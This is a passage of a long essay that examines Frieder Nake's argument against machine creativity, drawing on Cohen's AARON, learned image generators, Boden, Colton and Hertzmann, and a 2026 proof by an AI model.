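He is right about the top level, but it is hard to say what the border is. It cannot be the range of possible pictures, because a very simple program that counts through all combinations of coloured points would, given enough time, show every picture a screen can display, including any that a future genius might make. Nobody would call that program creative, because it has no standard for choosing one picture over the others. Cohen himself looked for the limit in such standards. The online magazine Right Click Save quotes him as writing that a program's creativity is ultimately limited by its ability to modify its own criteria, not its code.

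A programmer could also write rules for changing the criteria, and Nake would presumably reply that fixed rules still govern the changes. But people also get their standards from sources such as teachers, rivals and temperament. The example from the 1960s shows that people crossed one border, but not that they can cross every border or that whatever enabled them to cross that one lies outside all rules.

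### The can't-do-that list

In the 2007 essay *Forty-Five Years Later…*, Cohen says he would start AARON before going to bed and find a hundred original images in the morning, with better colour than he had ever managed himself. AARON could not pick out which ones to print. It also could not work out the implications of what it did so well and move on to new art. Cohen put both failings on his "can't-do-that list", but he doubted that they marked an absolute limit, because items had been dropping off such lists for forty years. He answered people who told him that computers can only do what you tell them to do by saying that the issue is then what you are able to tell them.

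Colouring had been on Cohen's list for years. Human colourists rely on a trained eye, and AARON could not see. In *The Art of Self-Assembly*, his paper for the seminar that produced Nake's grumble, Cohen (2009) explains how he got around this problem. Painters adjust one colour after another while looking at the canvas, and can hardly imagine a complete colour scheme in advance. A program can store a complete scheme if somebody tells it how to organise one.

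Cohen eventually found a simple method. For each image the program picks nine random numbers, three high, three medium and three low, and uses only these for the lightness and saturation (intensity) of its colours. A script sets how often each combination of high, medium and low values is used. For example, it might give 70 per cent of the colours high lightness and medium saturation, 20 per cent medium lightness and low saturation, and 10 per cent high values for both. One script produced silvery greys that Cohen would never have tried as a painter. He could neither predict what a script would do nor write one to get a particular effect. He let the program generate scripts and kept a handful whose results he liked.

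So Cohen gave the computer an explicit method of colouring that no human colourist uses, himself included. Nake's reply, in his discussion of the list, is that anyone who gets a computer to do what it supposedly could not has created a new, computable activity to replace the old one. On this view, human colouring is still on the list, and something else has taken over its function.

The two men agree that the program works differently from a painter, but disagree about whether that matters. Cohen is right to expect the list to keep shrinking if only function matters. But if process matters, nothing can leave the list however good the pictures become, so the list is little help in predicting what machines will achieve.

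Cohen did not conclude that AARON was creative, and according to *Mind, Machine, and Creativity* (Sundararajan, 2013), he consistently rejected claims of machine creativity. In the 2009 paper he says his goal had always been autonomy, with the program taking over more and more of the decisions. He found credit hard to assign because the program was not solely responsible for its output and he was not directly responsible for any single image. He therefore accepts much of what Nake says about AARON, but not the claim that it will "forever" remain within its confines.

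### Body, intuition and chance

Some people tell Nake that the only thing programs lack is a social and critical setting, and that he should wait until somebody embeds them in one. He answers that programs don't even have bodies, so they cannot be part of such a setting. He draws on two critics of artificial intelligence, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. Nake credits Weizenbaum with devoting much of his life to convincing others that people and machines are fundamentally different. He takes the idea that the missing body is "an absolute boundary" from Dreyfus, whose 1967 essay argued that computers must have bodies to be intelligent.

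But engineers can try to meet the requirement for a body. Cohen built AARON a painting machine that dispensed its own colours and washed out its own cups. Nake would not count this as a body in the relevant sense. He told DAM in 2025 that intuition is possible only in living organisms, which suggests that he means a living body. He does not explain what life contributes to intuition that a machine could not have.

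Nake's idea of intuition comes from Paul Klee, who wrote at the Bauhaus in 1928, "We construct and construct, but intuition still remains a good thing." For Nake, construction is the part of making something where people are fairly sure of the next step, and intuition is the part where they are not. He corrects Klee slightly by arguing that creation needs both and that each affects the other. He thinks the computer can contribute only to construction, and writes that in matters of intuition "we are left alone".

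If intuition means whatever people cannot state as steps, then by definition no written program can contain it. This definition depends on what people can explain about themselves, so steps could still be taking place in them unnoticed. In the same chapter, Nake himself warns that people who ask whether humans or machines are creative tend to define the terms to get the answer they want. In 2009 he remarked that the less we understand what happens when we act, the more inclined we are to call the act creative. If so, we will be less inclined to call a machine creative when we can read its program, whatever it produces.

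Programmers can use chance as a stand-in for intuition. In his paragraphs on computer art, Nake explains that an observer cannot say why an artist made a particular intuitive decision, and that random choice is the only way to simulate such a decision in an algorithm. In 2024 he told Le Random that he takes randomness as "the machinic correspondence to human intuition", adding that he meant this as "a little provocation". He was thinking of Jackson Pollock bent over a canvas on the floor, wondering whether there should be a bit of yellow somewhere in the dark. A program can settle the same question by drawing a random number, and an onlooker cannot see a reason for either decision. Unlike Pollock, though, a program that only draws numbers cannot look at the yellow and regret it.

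Nake stressed in 2025 that a computer calculates its random numbers and that they are not truly random. The program's substitute for intuition is therefore itself constructed. This fits Klee's pairing of construction and intuition, but it adds little to the case against machine creativity. An engineer can connect a computer to a device that measures electrical noise and get numbers that don't come from a formula, and nobody would say that the computer had acquired intuition.

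### From "irrelevant" to "never"

Nake's answers became more categorical over five decades. In 1971 he called the question irrelevant and gave no answer. In 2009 he wrote that "without any doubt" computers only operate. The 2012 chapter concedes that nobody can prove the absence of interest in machines, but still concludes that the machine "is not creative". In *An Interview with Frieder Nake* (2019), he again dismissed "is the computer an artist" as a "non-question", but this time he answered it, saying "It is, of course, not". Three years later, in an interview with the same title, he told Amerika that the computer has no creativity and that all creativity lies in the interpreting human mind.

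Nake made his most sweeping statement on 12 September 2025, at the opening of the exhibition in Berlin, when he said that a machine will never achieve anything comparable to human intuition. His earlier texts mostly concern what computers are and do, while "never" also covers machines that nobody has built yet. He supported the claim with the same appeal to living organisms that he had made before, and introduced it with the words "I firmly believe". Since people can firmly believe what they cannot prove, the claim is compatible with his admission of 2012. He also said that programming had taught him that a machine can't do anything by itself, but then corrected himself and said that it can show people their errors, though only because people have written programs that detect them.

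## Does his argument hold for systems that learn from examples?

Nake developed his argument by considering programs whose rules somebody had written. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion and Midjourney instead learn to make pictures from millions of example images. One half of his argument, that the computer only carries out operations, applies to them just as it did to the plotter programs. The other half, that a human being has thought out the class of images, is much harder to apply.

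### Removing noise

An image generator of this kind is an artificial neural network, a long series of multiplications and additions arranged in layers. Engineers call the multipliers weights, and a large generator has hundreds of millions of them or more. The weights start as random numbers, and training adjusts them.

Schubbach, in *AI and Art*, explains the idea behind diffusion models, which overtook earlier methods in 2022. Anyone can spoil a picture by gradually adding random noise, and engineers train a network to undo the damage. For a pixel with a brightness of 0.5, the training program might multiply the brightness by 0.8 and add 0.6 times a random number. If the random number is −1, the pixel's new value is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. The network receives the whole spoiled picture and estimates the random number used for each pixel. If its estimate for this one is −0.7, it is off by 0.3.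 The training program then calculates which way to move each weight to reduce the errors, and shifts all the weights slightly. It repeats this many millions of times, with different pictures and different amounts of noise.

To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise. The network estimates the noise, the program removes some of it, and after a few dozen rounds an image has formed. A text prompt can steer this process because the network trained on pictures with captions, so its estimates depend on the words. The prompt "a red horse on a beach" steers the image towards a red horse, and different starting noise leads to a different red horse. The same noise, prompt and settings produce the same picture, just as the same seed produces the same random polygon.

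People wrote the training program, but it contains nothing about horses. Whatever determines the look of a horse is spread over the weights, which no person wrote. The trained network is still an algorithm, since it is a finite, exact description of steps, and it defines an enormous class of images. But someone who writes a program for random polygons knows why the corners cluster towards the middle of the sheet, because they chose the bell curve, whereas nobody chose the network's weights in this way. Training also gets around Nees's condition that a painter first explain how he paints.

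### What Nake has said about machine learning

In his 2018 paper on machines, programs and aesthetics, Nake discusses at length one system that learns from examples. It is an algorithm that redraws a photograph in the style of a painting, published in 2015 by Leon Gatys, Alexander Ecker and Matthias Bethge, researchers in Tübingen. Their examples show a scene in Tübingen in the styles of Turner, van Gogh and Munch. Nake congratulates them on their technical success but describes neural networks as no more than layered and connected computations. He objects to the claim that the algorithm separates content from style, a problem scholars have written about at great length, and complains that the researchers never say what style is. He thinks their work has added nothing to the theory of style and that the images it has produced are only kitsch.

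Nake is a little unfair here, because the algorithm does define style, as the correlations between the features a network detects in a painting, regardless of where they occur. He half admits this when he notes that "style" means whatever the researchers have defined so that an algorithm can work with it. His better point is that the definition leaves out the artist's life, the period and the viewer's taste. That is a good reason not to call the result van Gogh's style, but it is irrelevant to the question of who thought out the pictures.

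Nake came closer to that question in 2019, when Smith asked him about the same algorithm in *An Interview with Frieder Nake*. He wondered what artist would seriously copy another's style, and later contrasted the "style simulators" with his own decision not to imitate Klee's line. When Smith pressed him on the surprising abilities of neural networks, he gave the answer he gives for any algorithm, that the people who built the system deserve the credit and that whatever emerges was implicit in it.

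Alan Turing had objected to this kind of reasoning in 1950, in a passage Fabian Offert quotes in *The Past, Present, and Future of AI Art* (The Gradient, 2019). Turing calls it a fallacy to assume that a mind presented with a fact immediately sees all its consequences, and he thinks there is merit in working them out. If he is right, the engineers' creativity in building a network does not make them the source of every picture it can produce.

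Nake (2020), in *Neural Networks & Aesthetics*, the outline of a one-week workshop for about sixty students in Bremen, took a portrait as its starting point. Christie's had sold *Edmond de Belamy* in 2018 for $432,500, against an estimate of $7,000 to $10,000. The Paris group Obvious had used a generative adversarial network, or GAN, an older type of learned image generator, and had signed the picture with a formula:

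min_G max_D E_x[log D(x)] + E_z[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

G, the generator, turns random numbers z into a picture. D, the discriminator, estimates the probability that a picture comes from the training set, and E stands for an average. Suppose D gives 0.9 for a real portrait and 0.2 for a generated one. The sum is log 0.9 + log(1 − 0.2), or about −0.33. If the generated portraits improve until D gives 0.5 for every picture, the sum falls to about −1.39. Training adjusts D to raise the sum and G to lower it.

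On his slides, Nake quoted a claim from the internet that the formula "reveals that the artist was not human", and introduced the next quotation as "similarly great". The formula does not describe a portrait. Obvious's system had trained on 15,000 portraits, and the same formula would have led to tulips if the system had trained on photographs of tulips. Nake understood this, and his outline explains that during "learning" (his quotation marks) the system extracts data from the portraits that later control the setting of the pixels. He still wrote that "the artists in real life are three students of Paris".

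This is hard to reconcile with what he told Munk, that computer and program can become an artist's medium only if the artist created the program. According to The Gradient, Obvious had sold a sample from a portrait GAN that belonged to someone else, the young artist Robbie Barrat. Perhaps Nake was using "artists" loosely, to mean the people who presented the picture as art.

Nake left the larger questions to his students. He showed them a definition of intelligence as the ability to perceive or infer information and retain it as knowledge, and asked whether a computer could have or do this. He also set a critical comparison of "learning" in neural networks and learning in humans as an essay topic. In another workshop that summer, he asked "who may actually be thinking an image?" and then asked the same about "an infinity of images". He listed candidates with question marks, including Pollock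 and Albers, and all of them were people.

Mark Amerika asked Nake about AI in *An Interview with Frieder Nake* (2022). Nake had written to him that artificial intelligence is a special case of computability, and that intelligence is more than computability. When Amerika asked about software as a creative partner, Nake said that people can either supply all the data before the program runs or supply data while it runs, in response to what has happened so far, and added, "That's all." This distinction does not account for what is unusual about training, which is that the data determine how the resulting system will work.

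In 2024 he admitted to Le Random that he was "not familiar with the current exciting technology" and did not really know whether things had changed. He was discussing gallery shows that may hide trivial software behind a breathtaking appearance. Asked later about neural networks and cybernetics, he talked about Chomsky's grammars instead. In his talk at DAM in September 2025, he ruled out machine intuition forever but did not mention image generators, and he seems to have published nothing on the subject in 2026. He does not say in any of these statements who thinks the class when its description comes from training.

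### Who thinks the class?

Nake's answer therefore has to be inferred. His 2019 remarks suggest that he would credit the builders, who design the network and the training program, choose the examples, look at samples and train again. Schubbach adds that such systems embody cultural values, including the ideal of realistic and coherent depiction, so the builders' aims shape every picture. The builders are like dog breeders, who deserve credit for a breed they produced through repeated selection, even though they didn't write its genes. But this authorship is much weaker than the one Nake claims for himself, which rests on having written the description.

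The builder's claim is stronger when one person controls the examples. Nake's slides included *Myriad (Tulips)* by Anna Ridler, who photographed thousands of tulips and labelled the prints by hand as training material. On the first day of the workshop, he had also given his students Georg Cantor's definition of a set as a collection of definite, distinct objects into a whole. A set can be specified by a rule or by a list of its members. Nake's artist writes the rule, whereas Ridler assembled members and left the computer to find a rule that fits them and extends to new cases. She thought about a class of images, but did not describe it with the exactness Nake requires. Offert also connects the two generations, arguing that GAN artists, like Nake, work with whole sets of images. He recommends small, hand-picked collections of examples because large standard ones lead to kitsch.

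The people who made the training images have a different kind of claim. Without them the generator would have nothing to work from, which is why Schubbach mentions copyright among the problems. But the painters whose portraits were used to train the generator for *Edmond de Belamy* worked between the 14th and the 19th century. Each made particular portraits, and none thought of the class of images that a computer would derive from all 15,000 portraits. They contributed to that class roughly as earlier painters contribute to a later painter's style.

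Nake's artist has to work out a procedure, whereas someone writing a prompt only has to say what the picture should show. The prompter seems to fit Nake's slogan best, because they think the image and leave the making to the machine, and "a red horse on a beach" even describes a class of images. But the prompt leaves almost everything open, much as LeWitt's instructions did, and the model's weights determine what LeWitt's assistants decided by judgement. The prompter's control is also unreliable, since Schubbach observes that a few extra full stops at the end of a prompt can change the picture considerably.

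His example of such work is *Théâtre d'opéra Spatial*, which Jason M. Allen made with Midjourney and which won an art prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. Allen selected the picture, added a head that Midjourney had left off one of the figures, and submitted it. Nake counts selection among an artist's tasks. By his standards, Allen's work could make him the author of the picture, but not of the class of pictures it came from.

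The remaining possibility is that nobody thinks the class. Builders set its outer limits and a prompter picks out a small part of it, but no person has thought out the description that generates the images. This seems the most accurate account of a large commercial generator. It does not make the machine the thinker, since a class of images may have no author, just as nobody in particular thought out the English language. But on this account Nake cannot deny the machine's creativity simply by pointing to the human who thought out the class, as he could with the plotter drawings. He has to rely on his arguments about interest and purpose.

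### Three kinds of creativity

The philosopher Margaret Boden, whose book *The Creative Mind* appeared in 1990, offers a more detailed way to ask what a program can do. She calls an idea creative if it is new, surprising and valuable. It may be new to the person who has it or new in history, a distinction close to Nake's between trivial and historic creativity. She then separates three ways of reaching such ideas:

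- Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as in a picture of an armchair shaped like an avocado.
- Exploratory creativity searches a space of possibilities that a set of rules or a style defines. Each new figure in Nees's *23-Ecke* is a very simple case.
- Transformational creativity changes the rules, so that ideas become possible that were impossible before. Composers who gave up the system of keys did this.

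Image generators produce new combinations and explore the space that their training defines. Nake's "pseudo-creativity" roughly corresponds to exploration, while his claim that humans can always cross borders concerns transformation. Offert supports him, writing that a GAN trained on van Gogh will produce interesting variations but never a picture that reflects on van Gogh's place in art history, because the training data are its entire world. This is a fair description of a system trained on one narrow set of examples, but it is less convincing for a generator trained on captions and pictures from every period, since that material contains a good deal of art history.

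Boden thought that programs could in principle show all three kinds of creativity. She considered whether a computer could "really" be creative a philosophical question that nothing a program did would settle. Nake could accept all of this, because Boden classifies what people and programs produce and how they produce it, and he is asking whether there is anyone there to whom it matters.

Simon Colton, a British computer scientist, wants people to take software seriously as an artist. He argued in 2008 that they would call a program creative only if its behaviour seemed skilful, appreciative and imaginative, and he designed The Painting Fool to meet these requirements. At an exhibition in Paris in 2013, the program painted visitors' portraits. It analysed newspaper articles, and their tone determined its "mood". When the news was gloomy enough, it painted no portrait and sent the sitter away.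 Otherwise, the mood influenced the style of the portrait, and the program compared the finished picture with its target effect.

Colton has identified what was missing from AARON, which could not judge its own pictures. A program can also meet or fail his criteria, whereas Nake never says what would count as a machine's interest. But a "mood" that consists of a score for newspaper articles is a good example of what Nake means by metaphor. Colton's test concerns what observers are willing to call creative, and they may be wrong, or may change their minds once they learn how the program calculates its mood.

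### Art as something between people

In *Can Computers Create Art?* (2018), Aaron Hertzmann, a computer scientist at Adobe, reaches nearly the same conclusion as Nake with a different argument. He reviews earlier technologies that automated parts of art, such as photography. People first feared them or denied that they had anything to do with art, and artists then found new work to do with them. He argues that art is something social agents create, so people cannot at present credit a computer with authorship, whatever its pictures look like. In a more recent interview, *Aaron Hertzmann on Caring about People*, Bauman reports the same view, that AI can automate certain tasks but authorship is a human social construct that depends on personal relationships and agency. Nake knew at least some of Hertzmann's work, since the reading list he prepared for the 2020 workshop includes a paper by Hertzmann.

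Learned image generators do not weaken Hertzmann's argument, because even a system that wrote all its own rules would not be a social agent. He does not need to find a person who thought out the class of images, and he needs no theory of intuition or living matter. However, his conclusion is less permanent than Nake's. He discusses ways it could change, and if people came to treat some machines as members of society, the reason for refusing them authorship would disappear. Nake's own view that society decides what is art would seem to allow this too, but he rules it out by saying "never".

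Hertzmann's argument is also more about credit for art than about creativity in general. Someone who accepts it can still think that a machine with no social standing might discover something important.

### Comparisons and a mathematical proof

Researchers have compared human and machine work since the first computer drawings. In a 1966 paper that Schubbach discusses, Noll described showing about a hundred Bell Labs employees a picture by Piet Mondrian and one from his own program. Only 28 per cent identified them correctly, and 59 per cent preferred the computer's. Noll had chosen a painting simple enough to imitate, run the program several times, picked the most suitable result and cropped it. He then photocopied both pictures so that the materials would not reveal which was which. The viewers were comparing the work of two human artists, one of whom used a computer, so their preference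 is not evidence that the machine was creative.

Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, compared language models with 100,000 people. The main task was to name ten words that differ as much as possible in meaning. A program scored each list by the average distance between its words, calculated from how people use them in large collections of text. "Cat, dog, hamster" would score low, and "cat, justice, volcano" much higher. Some models, including GPT-4, did better than the average person, but the more creative half of the people did better than the best models. The models were already old when the study appeared, so this ranking has probably changed. The task measures how widely someone searches for ideas, which is useful in creative work, but a list of unrelated words has no purpose beyond the test.

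A mathematical result from October 2026 is a much harder test of the claim that programs stay within their confines. It concerns two problems. The first, 3SUM, is to find out whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, as 7, −3 and −4 do. Simple methods take about n² steps. The second, all-pairs shortest paths, is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points. The standard method takes about n³ steps. Computer scientists had long assumed that no method could lower the exponents, and had used these assumptions to argue that many other problems were hard too.

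Both assumptions were false. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams (October 2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...*, lower the exponents from 2 to 1.9992 and from 3 to 2.9995. An internal model of the AI company Anthropic produced the proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened. The gain in speed is negligible. Even with a billion numbers, n^1.9992 is less than 2 per cent smaller than n². But the assumptions ruled out any reduction in the exponent, so even this small one refutes them.

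On Nake's scale, a result that nobody had achieved before belongs at the historic end. He has not commented on this result, but he could reply that the model never left its confines, because it ran on fixed weights and its proof obeys the ordinary rules of logic. A human mathematician who found the same proof would have obeyed the same rules, so if the confines include everything that logic permits, no mathematician has ever left them either. The program did go beyond them if they mean what experts in the field consider possible. The claim that programs have only pseudo-creativity is therefore either wrong for this system or true in a sense that applies equally to people.

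The implications for art are less clear. In mathematics, anyone with the necessary training can check whether a proof is correct, and the standard was fixed before the model started. In his 2018 paper, Nake calls mathematics the last refuge of truth, because truth there is a purely formal concept. There is no such test for a picture, and artists who cross a border often have to persuade others to accept a new standard, which the model did not have to do for its proof.

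The proof is also not evidence that the model was interested in 3SUM, wanted to know the answer or felt anything when it found one. A proof looks the same on paper whether a person found it out of curiosity, ambition or boredom. More discoveries of this kind would not affect Nake's claim about interest, because he never made interest depend on results.
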